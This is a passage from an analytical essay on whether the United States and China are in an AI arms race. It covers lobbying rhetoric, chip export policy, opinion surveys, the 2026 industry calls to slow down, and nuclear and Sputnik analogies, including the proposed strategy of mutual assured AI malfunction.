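An arms race may harm testing before it affects spending. Scharre worries that armed forces will put AI systems into use before they are ready, and describes the development of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft. Short of time, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. But the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival. Organisations can skip tests without being in a race, so skipped tests alone aren't evidence of one.

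To show that belief in a race had produced one, researchers would need evidence on several points:

- **The starting position.** The rival wasn't racing when the talk began. Rendall and colleagues offer some evidence for this in China's case.
- **Timing.** One country sped up after the other's announcements or programmes, and eased off when the other did.
- **Reasons.** Budget papers, minutes or interviews show that officials acted because of the rival, and would have chosen differently without it.
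- **Safety.** Companies or armed forces dropped particular precautions and gave the rival's speed as the reason, in private as well as in public.

Evidence about motives would be the hardest to get and the most valuable. American and Chinese spending on AI could rise together for years because chips improve and investors expect profits. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* calls this parallel modernisation, and on a graph it would look the same as a race. A company that wants lighter regulation may also cite China in public whatever its managers believe, so its speeches are weak evidence of why it is in a hurry.

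## How talk of a race is used in policy, and whether it persuades

A company's talk of beating China usually shows what the company wants from the government, though it may not reveal the company's motives. American companies and officials have used the arms-race frame to ask for military contracts, limits on chip exports, more chip exports, new data centres and fewer safety rules. The fullest history is Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article by critics of the frame. It discloses that Transformer's main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded two think tanks that appear to have shaped American policy towards China.

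### From China's 2017 plan to the chip controls

American talk of a race increased sharply in 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan included building a "first-mover advantage", in the translation used in *AGI*, a talk on racing and cooperation (Ó hÉigeartaigh 2019). Americans who were alarmed could therefore cite an official document.

Some of them soon used the alarm to argue for funding or against restrictions. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official eventually decided that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018 senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had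 obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned them that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones, which shifted the discussion from Facebook's use of people's data to national strength.

Military suppliers used the same argument. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that the country that brings new technology into warfare fastest wins. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement that said "America Must Win the AI War".

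In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the armed forces and AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon's AI budget request slightly more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, well short of what the commission wanted.

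In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed more sweeping export controls, which restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how an early concern that anyone might misuse advanced AI had become a concern about China in particular. After ChatGPT appeared that November, some officials also came to believe that the first country to build AGI would permanently dominate the others. In 2024, as Rendall and colleagues note, a congressional commission on China recommended a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI first.

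### Opposite chip policies from the same race

The Trump administration kept the talk of a race but used it to support nearly the opposite policy. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", that is, American chips, software and models. Phenomenal World (2025) describes exporting that stack as the administration's new priority. The administration also planned to let the chip companies Nvidia and AMD sell some of their products to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

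Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told an audience in September 2025 that selling these chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". At the same event, covered in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said she wanted export controls on the most advanced chips but thought it good to spread American technology abroad.

| | Restrict chip sales | Expand chip sales |
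|---|---|---|
| What winning means | Reaching AGI first | Most of the world using American technology |
| What a chip does in China | Helps a rival catch up | Keeps a rival dependent on American suppliers |
| Main supporters | Biden administration, Anthropic | Trump administration, Nvidia |

Calling AI development a race can't settle this dispute because the word doesn't specify the finish line. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was close, so they had less reason to cut off China's access to chips. Each position also suits its supporters' business interests, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, but either could still be right.

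Anthropic later described two scenarios for 2028. In one, America tightens its controls, democracies set the rules for AI, and they have their best chance of engaging China on safety. In the other, America does nothing and Chinese companies catch up. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* objects that Amodei had told a version of this story in January 2025, in which the decisive technology was due in 2026 or 2027. The claim that everything depends on the next two years gets weaker each time somebody repeats it with a later date, even though a forecast that slips by a year can still be roughly right.

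### Regulation as a handicap

In the US Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, industry witnesses linked light regulation with American values, and some senators then took up the idea, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026). One witness, Rijul Gupta of DeepMedia AI, warned senators not to adopt regulations that China had put in place. Lobbyists more often argue against regulation for the opposite reason, that China won't hold its companies back with rules.

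The campaign against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made AI companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them, used the second version. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws ran advertisements that said "we can't let China get the upper hand", as Lawfare reports.

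The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened by declaring a race for global dominance. It called for removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI laws, building data centres faster and buying more AI for the government, especially for defence. OpenAI had urged many of these changes in a submission that mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. Copyright is relevant to competition with China, since Chinese developers might train on the same books without paying. But a public fund to pay authors would also solve that problem, and talk of a race gives no reason to prefer looser copyright limits, which would cost OpenAI nothing.

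The argument is also used in election campaigns. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). It raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour AI development and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

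Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice": the belief that a country should give up safety oversight in order to win. Abiri doesn't dispute the race metaphor and asks instead whether the sacrifice would make a country more secure. It would do so only if:

- going faster produces a lead that lasts
- regulation slows innovation substantially
- the lead does more for security than the abandoned safeguards would have done

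Abiri disputes the first condition with figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two per cent in 13 months. The evidence against the second comes largely from environmental rules, which have generally had small effects on competitiveness. Abiri disputes the third by arguing that without safeguards, dangerous abilities such as help with biological weapons will spread to everyone. If each country deregulates because it fears the other, the result is a security dilemma.

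The third argument is the most convincing, because building an unsafe system first doesn't protect a country from it. The second is weaker, because a carmaker has years to adapt to an emissions standard, whereas a two-month safety review would use up much of a lead of only a few months. Abiri also attacks a stronger position than many politicians have openly taken. At the Paris summit in 2025, for example, Vice President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation". A speaker can use that phrase to oppose almost any rule without rejecting oversight in general.

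### The "dangerous fiction"

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the race to AGI between America and China began as a fiction. Writing in The Wire China in 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke pointed out that most of the Chinese government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, that the country's leaders had not made it a national target, and that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They argued that American companies were racing each other and using fear of Chinese AGI as a justification. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction dangerous partly because it could be self-fulfilling.

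The prize may still be real. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, quote Ó hÉigeartaigh as conceding that AI may plausibly at some point let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely. The Chinese government could therefore decide to pursue that prize whatever Americans say, and evidence about its priorities in 2025 can't rule that out for later years.

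### What Chinese officials and scholars say

China's AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of its AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Like the Internet+ plan of 2015, it aims to get industries to use the technology, and its most urgent goals are to strengthen the economy and address demographic problems. The government's main economic planning body has compared AI to general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

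The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Transformer describes it as less loaded than the English term because it suggests broad usefulness. The wording is weak evidence about anyone's aims, since "artificial general intelligence" also sounds dramatic mostly because of what people have predicted about it. China's five-year plan of March 2026 says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which is cautious but shows that the idea has reached official planning.

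In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes three objections to the race narrative. It leaves out how far AI development depends on cross-border supply chains and research. It rewards speed and makes sharing safety information politically awkward. It also makes each government more likely to interpret the other's precautions as hostile, which is especially risky with AI because a malfunction can look like an attack. Xiao accepts that competition will continue and recommends modest steps, such as technical exchanges on safety testing and a way to communicate about AI incidents.

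There is also good evidence that China competes. The 2017 plan openly aimed at leadership, and the head of Alibaba has called AGI the company's primary objective. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Transformer, says Chinese developers are "racing along other axes", namely efficiency, adoption and physical integration. They spend much less than American companies. Zhipu AI, one of the best-known Chinese developers, had raised about $2 billion when Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But a company that can't buy enough advanced chips may spend less no matter how ambitious it is.

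Chinese statements deserve the same suspicion as American ones. A government that is behind in computing power has a reason to say that it isn't racing, and it benefits diplomatically if the United States seems to be the only country racing.

### The racial history of the rhetoric

Kerry McInerney, who followed coverage of the AI arms race through daily news alerts in 2022 and 2023, argues that American reports draw on a long history of hostility to Asian people. Some present the contest as a clash between civilisations, which makes cooperation seem hopeless. Others repeat the American alarm of the 1980s, when Japanese industry seemed both technologically formidable and untrustworthy. McInerney calls the result "Yellow Techno-Peril", after the older "Yellow Peril".

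Asian Americans may be most at risk from such rhetoric. McInerney compares the murder of Vincent Chin, a Chinese American killed in 1982 amid anger about Japanese cars, with the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that looked for Chinese spies in American research institutions from 2018 to 2022.

McInerney chose articles by skimming headlines for relevance and then read them closely, so the study can identify a pattern but can't show how common it is or how it affects readers. Reporters also need to be able to cover censorship or espionage by the Chinese government. They can reduce the problem by naming the ministry or company responsible instead of writing "the Chinese".

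### Whether the words caused the policies

The rhetoric has often come shortly before a policy, but that doesn't prove it caused the policy. The evidence that it did is strongest for the chip controls. The commission had recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, and one of the people behind the 2022 measures had worked for the commission. In January 2025 Axios reporters wrote that "every background conversation" with President Biden's senior staff came back to China, so officials apparently made the argument outside speeches too. But they may have been responding to what they knew about China's technology and armed forces, and might have imposed the same controls without using the word "race".

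Invoking China does not always work, though Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. Altman's 2017 pitch did not convince at least one official who heard it. The House of Representatives passed the ban on state AI laws in May 2025, but it never became law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, as its opponents wanted, but his stated objection was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how dangerous their uses were.

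The dispute over chips illustrates a problem with any claim that talk of a race decided the policy. If the same talk accompanied both restriction and expansion, something else must have determined which one the government chose. It may have had more influence in discouraging a slowdown, which neither administration made its policy.

The essays in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) say that the race frame is powerful because it can be self-fulfilling. In one of them, the historian Lawrence Freedman describes how domestic pressures can lock states into competition as much as real geopolitical need does. A little direct evidence of an effect abroad comes from Sacks, who was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. Sacks heard a Chinese participant complain that the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who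 were arguing for safety measures. This is only one remark, but it describes a step the argument depends on, in which American rhetoric weakens Chinese advocates of restraint.

### Whether the frame persuades the public

An American survey experiment of 2019, which *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes, tested messages about the arms race. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. The others each read a short news article with one of these messages:

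- America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior national security official.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI even if this worsened the arms race. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some advantages.

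People weakly agreed with both statements. Their answers were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05), so many saw no conflict between arming and cooperating. The messages mostly made little difference. The call to stay ahead of China didn't noticeably increase support for military investment, while the warning with Musk's quotation reduced it by 27 per cent. Hawking's version of the same warning didn't have that effect, so the result may be due to the particular quotation or to chance.

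The experiment can't show what effect the arms-race frame itself has, because every participant read that a race was beginning. Testing that would require a group that read about the same investments without the word "race". The survey also dates from before ChatGPT, when AI was much less familiar.

More recent surveys measure how much Americans care about leading in AI. RAND, in *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), and Pew Research Center, in *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), asked only about leadership. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports a poll by the company Change Research that asked respondents to weigh leadership against regulation. Each organisation presents its survey as its own work.

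| Survey | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | 2,000 Americans | How important it is for the US to be the world leader in AI, from 0 to 10 | 72% gave at least 6, and 37% gave 10 |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 adults | How important it is for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
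| Swartz, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Whether they preferred stricter AI rules even if that might cede the lead to China | A majority preferred stricter rules |

RAND and Pew seem to disagree, but a commentator could truthfully report from Pew's figures either that 77 per cent of Americans think leading in AI is at least somewhat important or that only 43 per cent think it very important. RAND's question doesn't support its conclusion that the public sees AI as a contest America must win, because people can call something important without putting it ahead of anything else.

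The Change Research poll is more informative about policy because it made people choose. Most voters preferred stricter rules even when told, as lobbyists claim, that the rules might lose America its lead. More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, though by a smaller margin than Democrats. In an earlier Change Research poll from March 2025, majorities also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress, so these voters aren't indifferent to the competition. However, respondents could interpret "stricter rules" as they liked, and a specific rule with stated drawbacks might be less popular.

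Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports on another poll, which found that AI guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than the belief that America should lead China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, which represents musicians, actors and writers who want copyright protection, sponsored the poll.

None of these surveys varied the wording at random, so they show what people say when asked about the race, not whether hearing about it changed their minds. Years of warnings that America was falling behind may still have influenced people. In Pew's survey, 36 per cent of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12 per cent thought the United States was, though Pew didn't ask why.

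### The calls to slow down since September 2026

In September 2026 the leaders of the main American AI companies began to argue publicly against the race they were running. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the idea of racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes in the stakes (Curi, Mills and Fried, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Musk agreed. *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (The Straits Times, 2026) also reports that over 1,000 AI workers petitioned the US government. According to The AI Daily Brief, they asked it to support an international effort to pace development.

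Amodei's position had changed a good deal since earlier in the year, when he called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would keep going if democratic ones stopped. Trump's administration now used that argument against the companies. "We can't pause", said the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, "because the Chinese won't pause." Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that Trump blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said that "whoever wins AI wins". He also suggested that winning would help deal with the risks. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, likewise traces Trump's refusal to slow AI to the contest with China.

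Amodei hadn't abandoned the arms-race frame either. In the essay where he called for a slowdown, he also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports a complaint from Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, that Amodei accepted the eventual need for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. The two aims are compatible if, as Aschenbrenner argued, a lead gives researchers time for safety work. But under the plan, China would cooperate from a weaker position, so Amodei could hardly expect it to be popular there.

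Another researcher, Liu Shaoshan, observed that if AI decides national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company is no longer an ordinary business but "strategic infrastructure". China's commerce ministry used its own frame, calling the essay further proof that "the US is pursuing technological hegemony". The essay was one executive's blog post, and Trump had just dismissed its main proposal.

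By the end of November the companies had shifted from talking about winning to talking about limits. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human intelligence and require safeguards before each step up. Amodei called for a "speed limit" the same day, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). The phrase implies that speed itself is dangerous, which "guardrails" does not. But a speed limit normally applies to every driver, and someone else enforces it. The measures Anthropic announced bind only Anthropic. They are a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model and a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding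 the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that the company has said a meaningful slowdown would require several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to agree.

The delay is still better evidence of a change of mind than the essays, because Anthropic gives something up by delaying. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, responded to the September statements by pointing out that technology companies have often said one thing while paying lobbyists and trade associations to do the opposite. Brockman, for instance, helped launch Leading the Future a year before he proposed limits on superintelligence. If OpenAI's leaders now want binding limits, the super PAC and the company's lobbyists should stop telling legislators that such limits would hand the lead to China.

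## Comparisons with the bomb, Sputnik and the space race

Supporters of an all-out national effort on AI often cite the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. People who want limits on AI cite the treaties that the nuclear powers later signed. Readers can check both historical analogies against what happened.

### Six tasks for an analogy

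In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how American officials used history when they decided to fight in Vietnam. Khong argued that an analogy helps a decision-maker define the situation, judge how much is at stake and find a possible response. It also helps them assess whether that response would work, whether it would be right and what dangers it would bring.

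In 1965 many of President Lyndon Johnson's advisers compared Vietnam with Korea. The comparison made the war look like a communist invasion from the north, made the stakes seem higher and made sending troops seem like the natural response. Intervention also seemed right, and likely to succeed because American troops had saved South Korea. But the comparison also gave the advisers reason to fear Chinese intervention, since China had entered the Korean War when American forces approached its border. Khong thinks this helps to explain why Johnson increased the bombing gradually instead of hitting North Vietnam as hard as possible.

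President Trump made a similar comparison in November 2025 in the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an order to build an AI platform for scientific research at the Department of Energy. He said that America was in "a race for global technology dominance" and needed "a historic national effort, comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", which he called "instrumental to our victory in World War II".

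| Khong's task | What the comparison suggests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Define the situation | A contest like a world war | Who the enemy is, since the order names no rival |
| Assess the stakes | Victory or defeat | What America would lose by coming second |
| Suggest a response | One coordinated national programme | Whether many separate problems need one programme |
| Rate its chance of success | Good, because the bomb worked | Big national programmes that fell short |
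| Judge its morality | Right, because it helped win a just war | The dead of Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| Warn of dangers | Spies and leaks, which the order's security rules address | The arms race that followed, and harm from the AI itself |

Trump leaves readers to infer much of this. He also likens the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project only in "urgency and ambition", so it would be unfair to object that the mission isn't building a bomb.

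The order does show some urgency. It gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them. Its ambition is harder to compare with that of the Manhattan Project, which took 0.4 per cent of American GDP in 1944, according to Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl's *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). The same share today would be roughly $120 billion a year. Trump's order gives no figure, and six of its provisions apply only if Congress supplies the money ("subject to available appropriations"). That condition is routine, since a president can't vote funds, but it means that in November 2025 the comparison relied on money the government hoped to get rather than on a budget.

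The comparison between the Genesis Mission and the Manhattan Project is weakest as a forecast of success. The Manhattan Project had one product, and everyone would know whether it worked, while the Genesis Mission's challenges range from fusion to semiconductors. In 1971 President Richard Nixon called for the "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon" to be turned to conquering cancer. Researchers have since made great progress against many cancers, but they have not conquered cancer as a whole, partly because it is many different diseases.

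Khong could read memoranda and interview officials to see whether analogies had shaped their thinking or were only used to present decisions they had already made. A public order isn't enough to tell, because Trump may have chosen the programme before he chose the comparison.

### Apollo and the "Sputnik moment"

On the day Trump signed the order, the White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) instead described the mission as "inspired by the legacy of the Apollo Program". The energy secretary, Chris Wright, used both comparisons in one sentence of a Department of Energy announcement, saying that the country's brightest minds had answered the call "from the Manhattan Project to the Apollo mission".

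The Manhattan Project and Apollo were both large, federally funded and successful, but they had little else in common. The Manhattan Project was a secret weapons programme, while Apollo was a civilian one that the government publicised as much as it could, because much of the point was to impress the world. As guides to policy, the two comparisons conflict on whether to publish results or keep them secret. Wright's department set a goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, which fits neither model and is much harder to verify than a Moon landing.

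The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and the shock led Congress to create NASA and spend heavily on science education. A "Sputnik moment" is therefore a rival's success that shows a country it has fallen behind and must catch up. Investors in both China and the United States have used the term for AI. Kai-Fu Lee, a Chinese technology investor, applied it to the victories of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo over the best human Go players, which he said had set off a Chinese "AI fever". In January 2025 the American investor Marc Andreessen called the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 "AI's Sputnik moment".

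DeepSeek's R1 surprised Americans much as Sputnik had, but Sputnik reached orbit before any American satellite, while R1 roughly matched OpenAI's existing o1. Americans could reasonably conclude from R1 that their lead was shorter than they had thought, but not that they had lost it.

A space race can also be about prestige rather than security. The political scientist Joslyn Barnhart emphasised this motive in studying the American and Soviet programmes, and suggested that it might drive the United States and China in AI too. If so, a government might spend a great deal to be first even where being second would do it little harm.

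### Which parts of nuclear history researchers borrow

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, by Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University, reviews 43 works that apply lessons from nuclear history to AI. They draw on four quite different parts of that history.

| Part of nuclear history | What researchers use it for | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| From the discovery of fission to the first plans for control | How to handle a dangerous technology before it fully arrives | Hiroshima showed everyone the danger, while people still disagree about AI's |
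| Deterrence and Cold War rivalry | How rivals can avoid war | AI has uses throughout the economy and isn't one kind of weapon |
| The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and arms treaties | How to inspect, and how to limit the spread of a technology | Software is easier to copy and harder to detect than uranium |
| Rules for nuclear power | How to regulate companies and make them pay for accidents | AI systems are more opaque, and their safety goals can be vaguer |

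Researchers have drawn different lessons from attempts to keep work on the bomb secret. Katja Grace found that the physicist Leo Szilard had at best limited success when he tried in 1939 to persuade colleagues to keep their fission research secret. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that secrecy would not gain much time. Some people propose leaving most AI safety work until just before the most powerful systems arrive, when researchers will know more about them. Ord replied that if the leading AI developer's ideas leaked as fast as they did from Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's main laboratory, rivals would be too close behind for the leader to stop and do that work. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who studied early plans for international control of the bomb, objected to secrecy because they thought it had damaged deliberation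 within governments and trust between them.

Hatz argues that critics who list differences between AI and nuclear weapons often miss the analogy's uses, which don't require the two technologies to be closely alike. The analogy supplies concepts such as deterrence, offers warnings about what failed, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body.

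A concept or proposal can be useful for AI wherever it came from, but a warning from history applies only if the two situations are alike in the relevant way. The American plan for international control of atomic energy, which Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in 1946, failed partly because the Soviet Union thought it would preserve America's lead. That failure is a warning for AI only if rivals today would also refuse to accept a permanent disadvantage. They probably would, but the argument depends on this similarity between governments then and now.

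The review's selection criteria also favour the analogy. Hatz included only works that engaged with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI, so a work whose author looked at the same history and found nothing to recommend would not be among the 43.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, which takes its name and reasoning from nuclear strategy. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former Google chief, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate others through superintelligence can expect them to sabotage its project. They might damage it covertly, launch open cyberattacks or, if those failed, bomb its data centres. That expectation would give each state a reason not to try.

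The phrase "mutually assured malfunction" recalls mutual assured destruction, or MAD, the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, so neither dares to attack first. The Washington Examiner article *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* observes that such acronyms catch the public's attention well. Carol Cohn had earlier noticed how much nuclear strategists enjoyed their own acronyms.

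In "mutual assured AI malfunction", the word "malfunction" is a euphemism by the substitution test, although the acronym spells "maim". A machine that malfunctions usually breaks down by itself, but here a foreign government breaks it. "Mutual assured AI sabotage" is just as short and would probably reassure readers less.

The central criticism is that MAIM lacks the features that made MAD work. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a nuclear attack is a clear red line, because everyone would know it had happened. A state practising MAIM has to act before its rival has attacked anybody, so it must judge when a research project has become intolerable. Jason Ross Arnold adds in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that countries would struggle to observe one another's progress reliably. A state would be unable to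 deter a dangerous project it had missed, and might start a war over a harmless one it had misread.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves, is a usable red line. They also argue that a threat can work without an exact line. American generals have indicated that a cyberattack could bring a nuclear response if it were destructive enough, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. That example is suggestive at most, since a rival could have many other reasons to leave the grid alone.

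MAIM's proponents call the parallel with MAD "pedagogical" and say that their case rests on the features of AI. They offer American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme as a closer comparison. This is a fair defence of the plan, which could work without resembling MAD. But it means that MAD's long record of preventing nuclear war is no evidence for MAIM. Iran is a less comforting precedent, because the American efforts included bombing its nuclear sites in June 2025.

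Another objection is that MAIM threatens a state with a smaller loss than MAD does. A country that launches a nuclear attack under MAD can expect to lose its cities, which is far worse than not attacking. Under MAIM, a country building superintelligence can expect to lose the project, which it would also lose by giving it up. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND therefore doubt that the threat would deter a determined state. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even if it failed to deter such a state, because the state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and would reveal its intentions by doing so.

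Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn, however, that if such protection made AI projects very resistant to hacking and sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation.

Other strategists draw nearly the opposite advice from the Cold War. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient, to make conflict less tempting and allow American progress to continue. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favors resilience, along with mutual restraint, over threats of preventive war.

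Nuclear history has precedents for both MAIM and resilience. A 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences, which left cities exposed and so kept retaliation credible. Meanwhile, both countries hid missiles in submarines so that no first strike could destroy them all. MAIM in effect leaves data centres exposed like the cities, while resilience protects them more like the missiles in submarines. The history doesn't settle which comparison fits better, because that depends on whether a country that felt its AI project was well protected would slow down or race.

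### The German bomb and the missile gap

All these strategies require governments to know what their rivals are doing, and American experts have twice been badly wrong about that. In 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered fission the year before. But in June 1942 Hitler's government decided against a crash programme. Armaments minister Albert Speer and the project's physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the materials and workers were needed elsewhere.

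The Americans didn't know this, and Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists were right to press ahead given what they knew in 1942. But their mistake brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner and gave Soviet spies a design to steal. In November 1944 an American intelligence team in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, which meant there was no race. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project that winter, but nearly everyone else kept working on it, and the United States used the bomb against Japan.

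The missile gap was a less excusable error. After Sputnik, many American experts believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and might soon be able to destroy America's forces in a surprise attack. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Daniel Ellsberg, then a nuclear analyst at RAND, later reported that a secret 1961 intelligence estimate found four such missiles in the Soviet Union, all at one site, compared with about 40 in the United States. The US Army and Navy had doubted the gap, but other officials sidelined them.

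Belfield and Ruhl argue that the effort to close the imaginary missile gap hastened the arrival of missiles that leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. They warn more broadly against what the political scientist Charles Glaser calls "suboptimal arming", a build-up that poorly matches the danger a country faces. They think AI is especially prone to it because software is harder to verify than missiles. They cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who has pointed out that a country could fake advances in AI and lead others to spend heavily on abilities nobody has. Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles had a similar effect on American spending.

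Belfield and Ruhl's warning draws on two overestimates of rivals, but there have been serious underestimates too. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, about four years before the date the CIA had considered most likely. Belfield and Ruhl also reassured readers in 2022 that America and its allies dominated AI research and chips, but Chinese developers have since come much closer. These episodes are a reason to improve intelligence and give dissenters a fair hearing, which would help correct errors in either direction.

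In 2017, Sam Altman reportedly told US officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) relays a report that intelligence agencies looked into the claim and found no evidence of such a programme. If the report is right, Altman's phrase implied a hidden enemy programme, a deadline and a known remedy, which was to build AGI first. "China is investing in AI" would not have implied all this. Unlike Einstein when he gave his warning, Altman was asking for money for his own organisation.

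In 2024, the US congressional commission on China made a Manhattan Project for AGI its top recommendation. The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence behind the proposal "threadbare". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang opposed it because they thought China would notice a project of that size and try to stop it. The project could therefore create the security dilemma that its supporters believed already existed.

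### Treaties and inspections

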